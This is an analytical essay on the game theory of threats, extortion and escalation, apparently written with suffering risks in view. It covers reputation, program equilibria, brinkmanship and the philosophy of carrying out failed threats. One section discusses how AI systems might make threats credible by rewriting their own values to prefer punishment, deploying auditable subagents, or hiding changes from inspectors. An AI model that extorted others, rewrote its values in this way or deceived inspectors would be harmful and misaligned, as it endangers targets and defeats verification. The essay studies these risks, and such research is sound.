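But backward induction applies to every press. The tenth would cost Alice $50 and gain her nothing, so she wouldn't do it. Bob would therefore have no reason to pay after the ninth, which makes the ninth pointless too, and so on back to the first. Pressing once helps only if it changes what Bob believes about Alice or what it would cost her to finish. If Alice had already spent $450 of the $500 preparing the button, for example, a $60 deposit with a reliable third party would be enough to make her press it.

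This method is worse for the victims than a timer or a bet, because some of the harm happens even if the target then gives in. (A threat that leaves something to chance is a related device, in which the threatener exposes both sides to a risk of the full harm.)

### Reputation

Alice may have another reason to press if she expects to make more threats. Suppose she has ten targets, each with $10,000, and demands $1,000 from each in turn while the rest watch. If the first target refuses, pressing seems clearly worth the $500, since it could frighten the other nine into paying.

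Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, found that backward induction leads to a different answer. His threatener is a chain store that can start a price war against any rival that enters one of its markets. In Alice's version, the tenth target knows that Alice has nobody left to impress, so he refuses and she doesn't carry out the threat. The ninth knows that the tenth will refuse whatever happens, so ruining the ninth would also waste money. The same reasoning applies back to the first target, so all ten refuse. Selten called the gap between this conclusion and plausible behaviour a "disturbing disagreement", and thought that explaining what people do would take a theory of limited rationality.

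This conclusion implies that a rival who had watched the chain store fight every previous entrant would still expect it not to fight him, as Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*. They trace this to the assumption of common knowledge, which means that everyone knows the payoffs, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) shows that a very small doubt about the chain store's payoffs is enough to make reputation matter.

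In their model, the threatener is probably ordinary, meaning it would rather back down than punish if it had only one target. But there is a small chance that it is "strong" and would rather punish, perhaps because it enjoys being tough. An ordinary threatener then has a reason to imitate a strong one, since backing down even once would reveal that it is ordinary.

Alice's numbers fit this model. Suppose she is ordinary, but her targets initially think there is a 1 in 200 chance that she is strong. The table shows what happens in equilibrium.

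| Target | Chance of being punished for refusing, as the target sees it | What the target does |
|---|---|---|
| First to seventh | 100% | Pays |
| Eighth | 50% | Pays |
| Ninth | 5% | Refuses |
| Tenth, if Alice punished the ninth | 10% | Pays half the time |
| Tenth, if she didn't | 0% | Refuses |

If the first target refused, pressing would cost Alice $500, but backing down would cost her the $7,000 she expects from the next seven. She would therefore press, and because the target knows this, he pays. Near the end, she has less future income to protect. If the ninth target refuses, an ordinary Alice presses only about 4.5% of the time. When she does, the tenth target raises his estimate that she is strong from 0.5% to 10%, which is exactly his critical risk. Alice collects $8,000 on average, compared with nothing if everyone were sure she was ordinary. There is only about a 5% chance that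 she, or a strong threatener in her place, would ever press the button.

In general, a target pays if the chance that Alice is strong is greater than his critical risk raised to the power of the number of targets left, including himself. With three targets left and a critical risk of 10%, a chance of just over 1 in 1,000 is enough. In Kreps and Wilson's example, a rival enters a market unless the chance of a fight is at least one half. Even so, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the chain store is strong deters entry as long as more than ten markets remain.

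This rule makes reputation more powerful when the threatened harm is worse. If Alice's button did $100,000 of harm for the same $500, each target's critical risk would be 1%, and only the tenth target would refuse.

The doubt can take other forms. Milgrom and Roberts assume that the chain store loses money by fighting, but that rivals suspect it might be following a simple rule such as always fighting. Kreps and Wilson report Milgrom's observation that the threat could still work even if every rival knew the chain store was ordinary, as long as none of them was sure the others knew it.

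Reputation can make a threat credible only if the threatener cares about future encounters. By Kreps and Wilson's formula, if Alice valued each encounter less than a third as much as the one before, she would back down at the first refusal. Later targets must also find out what she did. Someone planning a single enormous threat at the end of a conflict may neither care about future encounters nor have later targets who would learn of it.

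Reputation becomes more dangerous when both sides have one to protect. Kreps and Wilson also consider a single rival that faces the chain store repeatedly and might be the type that always enters. Each side then keeps fighting, hoping the other will give in first, even though both are almost certain to lose money in the short run. If Bob were trying to convince Alice that he never pays, she might have to press him many times before either gave way.

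Clean evidence for these models is hard to find in business history. Milgrom and Roberts suggest that price wars between Folger's and Maxwell House coffee may have persuaded Folger's owner, Procter & Gamble, to stay out of New York City. They also mention shipping companies that sent out "fighting ships" to undercut new competitors, but admit that it is hard to know whether the companies were trying to deter others.

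### Programs that read each other

Reputation lets an ordinary threatener benefit from uncertainty about its motives. Computer programs could instead let a party show its opponent exactly what it will do.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considers players who submit programs that read the other players' programs and then choose actions for them. His main example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If both submit a program that cooperates when the two programs are identical and defects otherwise, they both cooperate. If one player submits a different program instead, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched does worse than under mutual cooperation. These are called program games, and a set of programs is a program equilibrium if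 no player could gain by changing only their own program.

Tennenholtz then extends the idea to other games. Each player has a minimum payoff that it can secure even if everyone else tries to minimize it. The players can submit programs that carry out an agreed outcome if all the programs match, and hold anyone who submits a different program to its minimum. Such programs can sustain any outcome that independent choices, including random ones, could produce, as long as each player gets at least its minimum.

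Equilibria between programs can include extortion. In the button case, Alice can guarantee herself $10,000 by leaving the button alone, but Bob can't guarantee himself anything, because she can always ruin him. Any payment from Bob to Alice between zero and $10,000 can therefore occur in equilibrium. Suppose Alice submits a program that presses the button unless Bob's program pays her $9,999, and Bob submits one that pays $9,999 only if Alice submitted exactly that program. Bob would lose his last dollar by changing his program, and Alice would lose the $9,999 by changing hers, so this is an equilibrium. A pair of programs that never pay and never press the button is also an equilibrium.

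Kalai and colleagues prove a more general version for two players who choose commitment devices, such as programs, lawyers or contracts. They call it a commitment folk theorem, after similar results about repeated games known as folk theorems.

Conditional commitments can contradict each other. If two shops each promise to charge $50 less than the other, no pair of prices satisfies both promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each player's commitment device respond to the other player's device instead of to the action that device chooses. They also let the players randomise jointly, which makes more outcomes possible. In one of their examples, Tennenholtz's programs can give both players at most 3⅛ each, while the new devices can give them 5 each.

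The commitments in this theorem are voluntary, because either player can play the original game without a device. That doesn't protect Bob from extortion, because Alice's device can press the button if he declines to commit.

With more players, the results depend heavily on what happens when commitments conflict. Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, assume that if the players' conditional plans don't settle on an outcome, everyone gets the worst payoff in the game. With four or more players, any outcome can then be an equilibrium, because the plans can be arranged so that no player can escape this payoff by changing only their own plan. They therefore also study a stricter equilibrium, in which no group of players can gain by changing their plans together.

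The theorems don't show which equilibrium the players will reach. Kalai and colleagues say that choosing among so many would require a good deal of coordination. Baumann finds no obvious answer to whether visible source code would favour threateners or targets, since Alice could commit to pressing and Bob could commit to refusing. He also mentions an argument that being worse at prediction can be an advantage, because if Alice can predict Bob perfectly but he cannot predict her, he can commit to refusing and know that she will see it.

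Tennenholtz's matching program is also fragile, because one extra space would make two otherwise identical programs defect against each other. Programs can try to simulate each other instead, but *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* proves that they cannot reach all of Tennenholtz's outcomes this way unless they share a source of random numbers. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models to work out roughly what an opponent's code does, so that a program can respond to it without a formal proof. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language-model agents wrote Python programs for repeated games, and some of the programs analysed the opponent's code and adapted to it. This is evidence that AI agents can use conditional strategies when both sides exchange all the relevant code, but reading a short Python program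 is much easier than working out what a large neural network will do.

### Extortion by promising a reward

Extortion through commitment can use a reward instead of a punishment. *Non-coercive extortion in game theory* (Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues, 2025) analyses an extortionist who tells one player, "Pay me, or I will reward another player for doing something that hurts you."

Suppose that if a rival opened a shop next door to a baker, the rival would lose $400 and the baker would lose $1,000. An outsider demands $300 from the baker and promises to pay the rival $500 to open the shop if the baker refuses. The payment would make opening the shop profitable for the rival, so the baker does better to pay the $300.

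The outsider has the same credibility problem as Alice, because it would rather keep the $500 once the baker has refused. Ramírez and colleagues therefore require the promise to be binding, and suggest that smart contracts, programs that carry out agreements on a blockchain, could make it so. This kind of extortionist can operate without a weapon if it has money, the ability to commit and a third party whose incentives it can change.

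### What could AI systems commit to?

DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026), suggests that advanced AIs might deploy subagents that have to follow auditable instructions. A human can hire an agent to carry out a threat, but it is hard to prove that the two have no private understanding. An AI, however, might be able to create an agent for that single task and let the target inspect it.

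DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* also discusses partial commitments. An AI could leave later bargaining decisions to a successor that its developers had trained to follow a particular decision theory, or put rules about bargaining in a public document that governs its behaviour. Interpretability tools, which researchers use to study what happens inside a model, might help others check the commitment.

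DiGiovanni counts changing one's own values as a commitment. An AI could make a threat credible this way by modifying itself to prefer punishing a target that refused, because carrying out the threat would then no longer be a sacrifice. In Kreps and Wilson's terms, it would have become the strong type. If the target could verify the change, the AI wouldn't need a reputation for carrying out threats.

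Targets could use new commitments too. In DiGiovanni's model, an AI can block information about the other side's commitments until it has made its own. If Alice knows that Bob won't learn of her commitment in time, she has less reason to make it. But she may block information about Bob's commitments for the same reason, and both may then commit to incompatible demands.

The model assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information. DiGiovanni doesn't expect either assumption to hold exactly, but thinks that relaxing them wouldn't greatly change which interventions look most promising. The model is therefore useful for showing what would happen if AIs could make fully credible commitments, but it provides little evidence that they will be able to.

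### Could anyone verify the commitment?

Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* gives reasons to doubt that AI systems will be able to make credible commitments to each other. Modern AI systems are large, complicated trained models that may be as opaque to each other as human brains are, unlike the elegantly designed systems that early writers on AI safety often imagined, which could read each other's source code. Leskelä also suggests that independently trained AIs could be worse than humans at showing that they are honest, because humans share an evolutionary history and have adapted to living together.

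Complete access to a system doesn't guarantee understanding it. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have mapped the connections between them, but they still cannot explain most of what the network does. An AI could redesign itself to be easier to inspect, but it might first change something elsewhere that the inspection wouldn't reveal. For example, Alice could secretly disconnect the button, then let Bob examine a subagent that will certainly press it.

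The parties could together build an arbitrator, a much more capable system that checks their commitments. If several parties of similar ability supervise its construction, none can easily bias it in secret. But it might need enormous computing power, and the parties would build it only if the agreements it made possible were worth more than the resources it required. Leskelä also considers networks of trust. If A and C cannot verify each other but both can verify B, they could make agreements through B.

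These difficulties may protect targets less against very severe threats, since Bob may still have reason to pay even if an inspection leaves him almost sure Alice is bluffing. He needs some assurance that paying will spare him, which an opaque threatener may find hard to give. But a threatener could use an imperfect commitment, even one far too unreliable for a peaceful agreement in which each side had to trust the other with everything it owned.

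Delay is a more serious obstacle. Baumann points out that a threatener who can act only long after the conflict is over will struggle to show commitment, and cannot carry out part of the threat first. This matters for s-risks because causing suffering on that scale would take resources that nobody has yet. A threatener today would have to convince its target that its successors will acquire those resources and then use them on a punishment that no longer serves any purpose. An auditable subagent would help only if it survived that long, kept the same instructions through every upgrade, and the threatener's successors were unable or unwilling to switch it off.

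## How does a limited conflict escalate to extreme threats?

Alice set out to extort money from Bob, but threats of catastrophe can also grow out of a modest dispute that neither side meant to escalate, even when each step seems sensible to the side taking it.

### The dollar auction

*The Dollar Auction game* (Shubik, 1971) introduced a simple model of escalation. An auctioneer sells a dollar bill to the highest bidder, and bids rise five cents at a time. Every bidder, including those who lose, must pay their own highest bid.

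Suppose Alice bids 5 cents and Bob bids 10. In *The Dollar Auction with Spiteful Players* (2017), Alice can then withdraw and lose 5 cents for certain, or bid 15 cents and hope to gain 85. If she raises, Bob faces the same kind of choice. The incentive to raise remains when the bids reach a dollar. If Bob has bid $1.00 and Alice's last bid was 95 cents, withdrawing costs her 95 cents, but winning with a bid of $1.05 would cost her only 5. In experiments, the dollar sells for well over a dollar more often than not, according to *Spiteful Bidding in the Dollar Auction*.

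A bidder can get trapped without committing the sunk cost fallacy (continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it), though people often blame it. Alice's 95 cents are gone whatever she does, so bidding another 10 cents for a chance to win a dollar is worthwhile if she thinks Bob is more than 10% likely to quit. Setting a limit beforehand doesn't help much, because she can make the same calculation again when she reaches it.

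Ødegaard and Zheng (2017), in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, worked out what fully rational bidders would do. In one equilibrium, whoever is behind raises 90% of the time. Each raise costs 10 cents and has a 10% chance of winning the dollar, so the bidder is indifferent between raising and quitting. Once two people have bid, together they pay $1.05 on average, and more than $3 about one time in twenty. Shubik had conjectured that rational bidders would on average pay more than the dollar was worth. Ødegaard and Zheng proved that the average for the whole auction is at most a dollar, because there is always some chance that nobody makes a second bid.

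There is also a peaceful equilibrium, in which somebody bids 5 cents and the others let them have the dollar because they expect a ruinous duel if they join in. Many other equilibria lie in between, so Ødegaard and Zheng suggest that escalation in experiments may just be a failure to coordinate on a good one. This could explain why bidders get into duels, but not why auctioneers make money on average, since no equilibrium gives them an average profit. For auctioneers to profit on average, the bidders must be misjudging each other or want something besides the dollar, such as seeing the other bidder lose.

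### Wars of attrition

In a war of attrition, two parties want the same prize, and the first to quit loses. Both spend resources by continuing to fight rather than by bidding. Suppose the prize is worth $1,000 to each party and fighting costs each $50 a day.

*Wars of Attrition* (Levin, 2004) shows that in the symmetric equilibrium, each side quits at a rate equal to the daily cost divided by the prize, which here is 5% a day. This rate makes the other side indifferent between staying and quitting. Staying another day costs Alice $50 and gives her a 5% chance of winning $1,000, which is also worth $50. If Bob were more likely to quit, she would certainly stay, and if he were less likely to, she would quit at once.

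If each side quits at a rate of 5% a day, the fight ends at a rate of 10% a day and lasts ten days on average. The two sides together spend an average of $1,000, which is the whole value of the prize. About 5% of fights last more than thirty days and cost over $3,000.

The model also has equilibria in which one side gives up immediately because the other would never quit. These waste nothing, but each side would prefer to be the one that stays. If the prize is worth twice as much to Bob as to Alice, Alice oddly wins two times in three in the equilibrium where both fight. Levin thinks it may be more realistic for her to drop out at the start. The model is therefore more useful for showing how much two sides can waste than for predicting who will win.

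Levin also considers a small chance that a side will never quit, like the "strong" threatener in Kreps and Wilson's model. Suppose that chance is 5% for each side. Every ordinary fighter quits by day 60, so if both sides are still fighting then, both must be the kind that never quits. This happens in only one in 400 fights.

A conflict like this can continue without a threat of catastrophe, because the daily losses stay the same. But a side that has suffered those losses for thirty days and sees no end has a reason to look for a way to frighten the other side into quitting.

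### Raising a shared risk

A nuclear power can't credibly threaten to start a war that would destroy it too. Schelling's solution was the threat that leaves something to chance. A state can take steps that might lead to a war nobody chooses, and leave its opponent to decide whether to let the danger continue. This is usually called brinkmanship, and History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* quotes Schelling's description of it as "the deliberate creation of a recognizable risk of war". He compared the two sides to climbers near a cliff. Neither would deliberately jump, but either can frighten the other by moving closer to an edge with loose stones.

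Powell (2003) turned this into a model in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*. He defines a side's resolve as the largest risk of disaster it would accept if doing so were sure to make the other side yield. Resolve in this sense is closely related to the critical risk in Ellsberg's account of blackmail.

Resolve = (gain from prevailing + cost of yielding) ÷ (gain from prevailing + cost of disaster)

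Suppose Alice and Bob both claim $1,000 that neither of them has yet, and a disaster would cost each of them $9,000. If yielding only means giving up the claim, each has a resolve of $1,000 ÷ $10,000, or 10%.

Crises happen when each side thinks it may be the more resolute. If both knew which side was, the less resolute one would yield before taking any risk. Suppose Alice will accept a total risk of disaster of no more than 5% and Bob no more than 8%, and neither knows the other's limit. The first round of their quarrel carries a 0.5% chance of disaster, the second 1%, the third 2% and the fourth 4%. After three rounds the total risk has reached about 3.5%. A fourth would take it to 7.3%, so Alice yields. But in about one such quarrel in 29, the disaster happens during the first three rounds, before either side has reached its limit.

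Powell compares escalation to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk. The more resolute side, meaning the one willing to accept more risk, wins, but both sides face the level of risk reached when the loser drops out. Both usually stop well short of the most risk they would accept, because going further makes the other side only somewhat more likely to surrender. In one of his examples, a side willing to accept a 10% risk runs a risk of about 1.5%. The risk is greatest when it is unclear which side is more resolute.

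Anything that makes disaster less harmful to one side increases its resolve. Powell concludes that unless an American missile defense were extremely effective, it would probably raise the risk of a nuclear weapon hitting the United States. The government would be willing to push harder in a crisis, even if it didn't overestimate the defense.

*We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2019) applies a similar model to the Cuban missile crisis. Each day, either side can yield, and if neither does, there is some chance of disaster. The table shows some of its results for different dates, assuming the crisis has lasted until then.

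| Date in October 1962 | Chance of disaster if neither side yields that day | Chance that each side yields | Overall chance of disaster that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1% | 1.5% | 1% |
| 20 | 6% | 14% | 4.5% |
| 22 | 10% | 14% | 7% |
| 24 | 20% | 18% | 13% |
| 26 | 50% | 23% | 30% |
| 27 | 75% | 21% | 46% |

The first column of percentages consists of informed guesses. President Kennedy thought the chance of war was 20% when the American blockade of Cuba began on the 24th, whereas Ellsberg, then a junior adviser, and his superiors put it between 0.1% and 1%. Dixit and colleagues put the risk of disaster over the whole crisis at 58%, but multiplying out their daily figures gives only about 16%, because in the model one side usually yields within the first week. If neither side had yielded before the 28th, the chance of getting that far without a disaster would have been about 4%. Since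 the world did get that far, Dixit and colleagues' guesses are probably too high, although the world may also have been very lucky.

Some evidence suggests that governments have thought this way. Powell cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who found that American officials in 1962 believed war could come without anyone deciding to start it, accepted some risk of this, and used that risk to pressure the Soviets. A contributor to RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II-5* is more sceptical about the idea's later influence, and argues that it survived in syllabuses and policies mainly because it was already there.

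### Retaliation that grows

Suppose Alice and Bob only want to get even, but each counts an injury received as 25% larger than the same injury inflicted. Bob does $100 of damage to Alice. It feels like $125 to her, so she does $125 of damage to him, which feels to him like about $156. The tenth reprisal does about $930 of damage and the twentieth about $8,700, which is most of what either of them owns. The spiral would die out only if each returned less than 80% of the injury they felt.

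The 25% figure is invented, and the idea that governments or AI systems would have such a bias in a serious conflict is conjecture. An AI system that measured damage accurately might avoid the bias, but it could still disagree with its opponent about the default outcome, and therefore about which act was the original harm and which was the retaliation.

Accidents and unauthorised acts can look deliberate. On 27 October 1962, a Soviet commander in Cuba shot down an American spy plane because he read his orders more broadly than Moscow had intended. The same day, the crew of a Soviet submarine that had been warned to surface considered firing a nuclear torpedo. Three officers had to approve the launch, and one refused. An American general also sent nuclear bombers beyond their usual turning points without telling Kennedy. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, only protested, but he could easily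 have mistaken the flights for preparations for an attack.

Dixit and colleagues point out that neither leader fully controlled his own side. This helps make brinkmanship credible, because a leader without full control doesn't have to pretend that war might start by accident. The other side also has to guess which provocations were ordered. In an article on the psychology of brinkmanship, Pauly and McDermott stress that leaders differ in their tolerance for risk, emotional self-control and resilience, so two leaders could respond very differently to the same accident.

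Wilfred Wan gives a recent example in the Global Challenges Foundation's *Multi-domain escalation risk*. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones damaged more than 40 Russian strategic bombers, which are part of Russia's nuclear forces. Wan thinks that if Russia had seen the attack as a Western attempt to weaken those forces, the conflict could have escalated much further, possibly to nuclear weapons.

### Vows that make retreat expensive

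In Powell's formula, a public vow increases resolve by making it more costly to yield. Suppose Alice publicly vows never to give up her claim to the $1,000. If backing down would now lose her $2,000 worth of reputation as well as the $1,000, her resolve rises from 10% to 30% ($3,000 ÷ $10,000).

If Bob makes a similar vow, his resolve also rises to 30%. Neither has gained an advantage, but both will now accept three times as much risk over the same $1,000. If another pair of vows raised the cost of yielding to $5,000, both sides' resolve would rise to 60%. Each vow is a sensible response to the other side's last one, and a side that takes one back loses the reputation it staked. This follows from the formula, provided the vows are sincere and the audience would punish a retreat.

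Retreat did hurt Khrushchev politically. When his colleagues removed him from power two years after the missile crisis, his Cuban adventure was one of their main charges against him. Kennedy had helped to limit the damage by offering to remove American missiles from Turkey a few months after the crisis, but the offer would lapse if the Soviets mentioned it in public. Secrecy allowed Kennedy to make a concession with less political damage to himself.

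### Do the rungs of the ladder hold?

The best-known model of escalation is the ladder in Herman Kahn's 1965 book *On Escalation*. Its 44 rungs run from an "ostensible crisis" to "spasm" war, in which both sides fire everything they have. Six thresholds separate groups of rungs, including the first use of nuclear weapons and the point at which the sides start to target cities.

Kahn's escalation ladder describes possible levels of conflict, and he didn't claim that every conflict has to climb it. The sides can skip rungs, stay where they are or climb down. The ladder provides safety only if both sides recognise the thresholds and expect each other to stop at them.

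No conflict between nuclear powers has ever crossed the most important threshold, the use of a nuclear weapon, so there is no direct evidence of whether escalation could be controlled afterwards. The Heritage Foundation (2025), a conservative American think tank that questions the usual assumptions about nuclear escalation, acknowledges that many Cold War leaders thought any use of smaller nuclear weapons would risk a catastrophic exchange. Some analysts say that Russian planners believe limited nuclear use could stay limited. Costlow (2023) warns that believing escalation is inevitable could be self-fulfilling. A leader who is sure that the first small explosion will lead to all-out war has little reason to hold back after it.

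Newer weapons may also make thresholds harder to see. Wan argues that cyberattacks and attacks on satellites can affect both conventional and nuclear forces, and that states have few shared norms about them. He also thinks states tend to believe, wrongly, that their advanced capabilities will let them control escalation. Researchers have begun to study in simulated crises whether AI systems would recognise and respect such thresholds.

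### Why conflicts often stay limited

Most disputes never come close to catastrophe, and even wars often stay within limits that no treaty requires. Schelling explained this with focal points, which are outcomes that stand out so clearly that each side can expect the other to choose them without discussion. In the Second World War, for example, both sides could settle on "no gas" without negotiating, but a rule allowing some gas would have required them to work out how much, where and against whom. He thought the line between nuclear and conventional weapons worked similarly, because using even a very small nuclear weapon crosses it.

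Fear of what the other side might do next also limits escalation. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, Powell (2015) adds military strength to his model and finds that a challenger uses less of it when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute side. More force would help the challenger win but also increase the risk of disaster. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that states can manage this trade-off if they have a conventional option that is strong enough to work but limited enough to avoid crossing thresholds they want to respect.

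Fighting also gives the sides information. Each day that Bob holds out, Alice learns that he is more determined than she thought, and she may eventually prefer to settle. The two sides can also keep talking. Throughout the second week of the missile crisis, Kennedy chose the mildest options his advisers were discussing, and Khrushchev sent him private letters while condemning the blockade in public.

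Fear of escalation can also lead a state to use more force. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, models a conventional war that might turn nuclear by accident at any moment. Evenly matched wars last longer, which leaves more time for an accident. In one numerical example, a war between equals has a 9% chance of ending in a nuclear exchange, compared with about 3.5% for a war that one side is 90% likely to win. A state that fears escalation may therefore avoid a fight, or it may use overwhelming force to finish one quickly. Schram suggests that this helps explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 so harshly. He assumes that a quick, massive attack is no more likely to provoke a nuclear response than a slow one, and says that future work should drop this assumption.

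### From destruction to suffering

Any of these conflicts could end with both sides destroyed, which would be terrible but not necessarily an s-risk. An agential s-risk requires someone to create suffering deliberately.

An escalating conflict can leave Alice needing a threat worse than her last one. Threats of destruction are limited by what Bob has, and she may already have threatened all of it, or the fighting may have destroyed most of it. She could then threaten to make other beings he cares about suffer, since threats of suffering have no such limit.

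Such a threat would also solve a problem with brinkmanship, which is that a shared disaster frightens both sides. Suppose Alice makes the disaster include suffering that doesn't matter to her but that Bob considers as bad as losing another $90,000. By Powell's formula, Bob's resolve falls from 10% to 1%, while Alice's stays at 10%. If both know this, Bob gives in at once and nobody suffers.

But Bob might find a threat that Alice doesn't expect and dreads just as much. Once both know about both threats, each has a resolve of about 1%. If they then ran about a tenth of the risk of a disaster about ten times worse, their expected losses would be roughly unchanged. The expected suffering would probably still increase, for two reasons. First, Alice and Bob become more cautious only in proportion to how much they themselves care about the disaster, and the victims' suffering might be far greater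 than their concern reflects. Second, vows and misread accidents can keep the risk high when the stakes rise.

Up to this point the argument follows from the models, given their assumptions. The claim that powerful parties in a real conflict would take this step is conjecture. They would need a way to create suffering that takes few resources, an opponent known to care about that suffering, and few scruples. Kidnappers and torturers already use suffering as leverage, but nobody has seen a conflict in which both sides could do so on a vast scale.

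A focal limit might prevent escalation to extreme threats. "No deliberate suffering" is about as simple a rule as "no gas", and violations should be easier to notice than most because a threatener would have to reveal its preparations to frighten anyone. But the parties would probably have already broken several other limits, and if the victims were a new kind of mind, there would be no history of restraint to support the rule.

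## Is it rational to carry out a failed threat, or to refuse every threat?

Alice has threatened Bob, and he has refused to pay. Pressing the button now would cost her $500 and gain her nothing. If Bob can work this out beforehand, she can't threaten him effectively without something like a timer, a bet or a reputation to protect. Some philosophers have found this hard to accept, and ask why it should be irrational for Alice to carry out a threat if she would do better by being someone who carries out her threats. They were mostly writing about nuclear deterrence, but their arguments apply to Alice too.

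### Kavka's paradoxes

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by really intending to retaliate. Leaks or spies would probably expose a bluff. But if the enemy attacked anyway, retaliating would kill many millions of innocent people, and the fallout might destroy humanity. The nation would then have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

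Kavka argues that it is right for the nation to form the intention, although it would be wrong to act on it. The intention will very likely prevent an enormous and unjust harm, and it carries only a small risk of leading to a massacre. He assumes that when a disaster of this kind is at stake, people should do whatever has the best expected results, provided it carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. He includes this limit so that even someone who thinks it is always wrong to kill the innocent could accept the assumption.

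Kavka's conclusion contradicts a principle that most people take for granted, that it is wrong to intend to do something you know is wrong. The principle seems to cover conditional intentions too. If a man resolves to kill his neighbour at the next insult, most people would think him nearly as bad as a murderer, even if the neighbour stays polite. Kavka replies that intentions usually matter because of the acts they lead to, whereas a deterrent intention also changes what other people do. If it works, nobody performs the terrible act, and the person who forms the intention may have no desire to retaliate.

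A rational and morally good leader can't simply decide to retaliate, because she knows she would have conclusive reasons not to when the time came. To form the intention, she would have to make herself a worse person, for instance through a re-education programme that left her caring more about revenge than about innocent lives. Kavka thinks it could be her duty to try to do this, and that a leader who was already vengeful might do wrong by reforming.

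Such a leader would be dangerous if deterrence failed, since she would now want to carry out the threat. Kavka accepts this risk as part of the tradeoff. The risk would be worse if she had threatened prolonged suffering, because her desire for revenge could keep it going long after it had stopped serving any purpose.

Kavka admits that few real situations meet his conditions, since bluffing is usually a promising alternative. David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, agrees with him about the paradox but thinks it has nothing to do with the nuclear deterrence that the United States practised. Kavka's moral argument also doesn't support extortion, because it concerns threats that prevent a grave injustice. But Alice has the same problem about rationality as the leader, because she would gain by intending to press the button and lose by pressing it.

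### Does a rational policy make the act rational?

In 1984 the philosopher David Gauthier argued that someone in this position should carry out the threat. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991) reconstructs his reasoning as follows. Forming the intention to carry out the threat has the best expected results, so it is rational to form it. Nobody can rationally intend to do something irrational, so carrying out the threat must also be rational, even though it makes things worse for the person who does it.

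Suppose Alice thinks Bob is 80% likely to pay if her threat is sincere, and certain to refuse if it isn't. A sincere threat is worth $700 to her on average (80% of $1,000, minus 20% of $500), and an insincere one is worth nothing. On Gauthier's view, if Bob refuses, she should press the button. She knew there was a 20% chance of this and made the threat anyway because the policy was a good one.

Lewis replies that forming an intention and acting on it are separate acts, so it is consistent to approve of the first and condemn the second, even if the first causes the second. MacIntosh describes another objection, from Mark Vorobej, that uses Gauthier's own standard against him. Before Bob answers, Alice's best disposition is to carry out her threat if he refuses, but once he has refused, her best disposition is to let the matter drop. If she should always act on the best disposition, she should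 now keep her $500.

Gauthier could answer that nobody would fear a policy that Alice abandons as soon as following it would make her worse off. That is true, and it explains why she might want to make herself unable to abandon the policy, but it doesn't give her a reason to press if she still has a choice.

MacIntosh rejects Gauthier's argument but thinks retaliation can be rational because it may be rational for Alice to change what she wants. If she comes to prefer pressing after a refusal, then pressing is rational in the ordinary sense that it gives her what she prefers. Lewis considers a similar idea and answers that if the new desire clashes with the rest of her desires, acting on it doesn't serve her desires as a whole. An AI system that could edit its own values might remove the clash by editing its other desires as well.

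### Bombs and coconuts

In his best-known reply to Gauthier, *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), Derek Parfit imagines two people on a desert island who can each see what the other is disposed to do. One has a bomb and becomes a threat-fulfiller, someone who carries out threats even when doing so is much worse for him. He plans to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to blow them both up. Her only defence is to become a threat-ignorer, someone who ignores threats whatever the consequences, since he has no reason to threaten a person who won't respond.

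She manages it, but has bad luck. In a momentary lapse, he threatens to set off the bomb unless she gives him a coconut. She refuses, and they both die.

Parfit accepts that it was rational for her to become a threat-ignorer, but denies that it was rational to die for a coconut. Gauthier at first accepted that dying was rational too, but later said that people need not stick to a disposition once they learn that acquiring it has made their lives go worse. Parfit then changes the story so that being a threat-ignorer had already saved her life once, which made acquiring the disposition good for her overall. Under Gauthier's revised rule, she should still refuse and die, even if a rescue party had just landed on the beach.

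Gauthier could avoid this by requiring the disposition to be useful at the moment of acting. But then it would also be rational to break a promise whenever one could do so secretly and profitably, and he had set out to show that keeping promises is rational.

Parfit adds a case based on Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber sees this and realises that threats are now useless. Taking the drug is clearly sensible. While insane, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier's view implies that burning them is rational, because a useful disposition caused it. Parfit finds it much more natural to call the burning an unfortunate side effect.

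These examples make a strong case that an act isn't rational just because the disposition behind it is useful. But they don't show that rational agents won't carry out threats. Parfit agrees with Gauthier that people should acquire the most useful dispositions if they can, and disagrees only about whether the resulting acts are rational. If Alice has made herself someone who carries out threats, she will press the button whichever of them is right. Their dispute matters more if she can still choose whether to press it. It also affects whether a rational agent could make a sincere threat just by deciding to.

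### Gauthier changes his mind

By *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier had given up much of his earlier position. He compares a promise with a threat, using two neighbouring farmers. One promises to help with the other's harvest in a fortnight if the other helps with his this week. Once the first farmer has had the help, keeping his promise leaves him worse off than breaking it, but still better off than if he had never made it and they had each harvested alone.

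The farmers also share the upkeep of a lane. When the neighbour plans to stop contributing, the farmer threatens to let the lane fall into ruin. If the neighbour stops anyway and the farmer carries out his threat, he ends up without a usable lane. If he had never made the threat, he could have maintained the lane alone, which he would have preferred. Gauthier therefore concludes that carrying out a single failed threat is normally irrational, even though keeping a costly promise can be rational.

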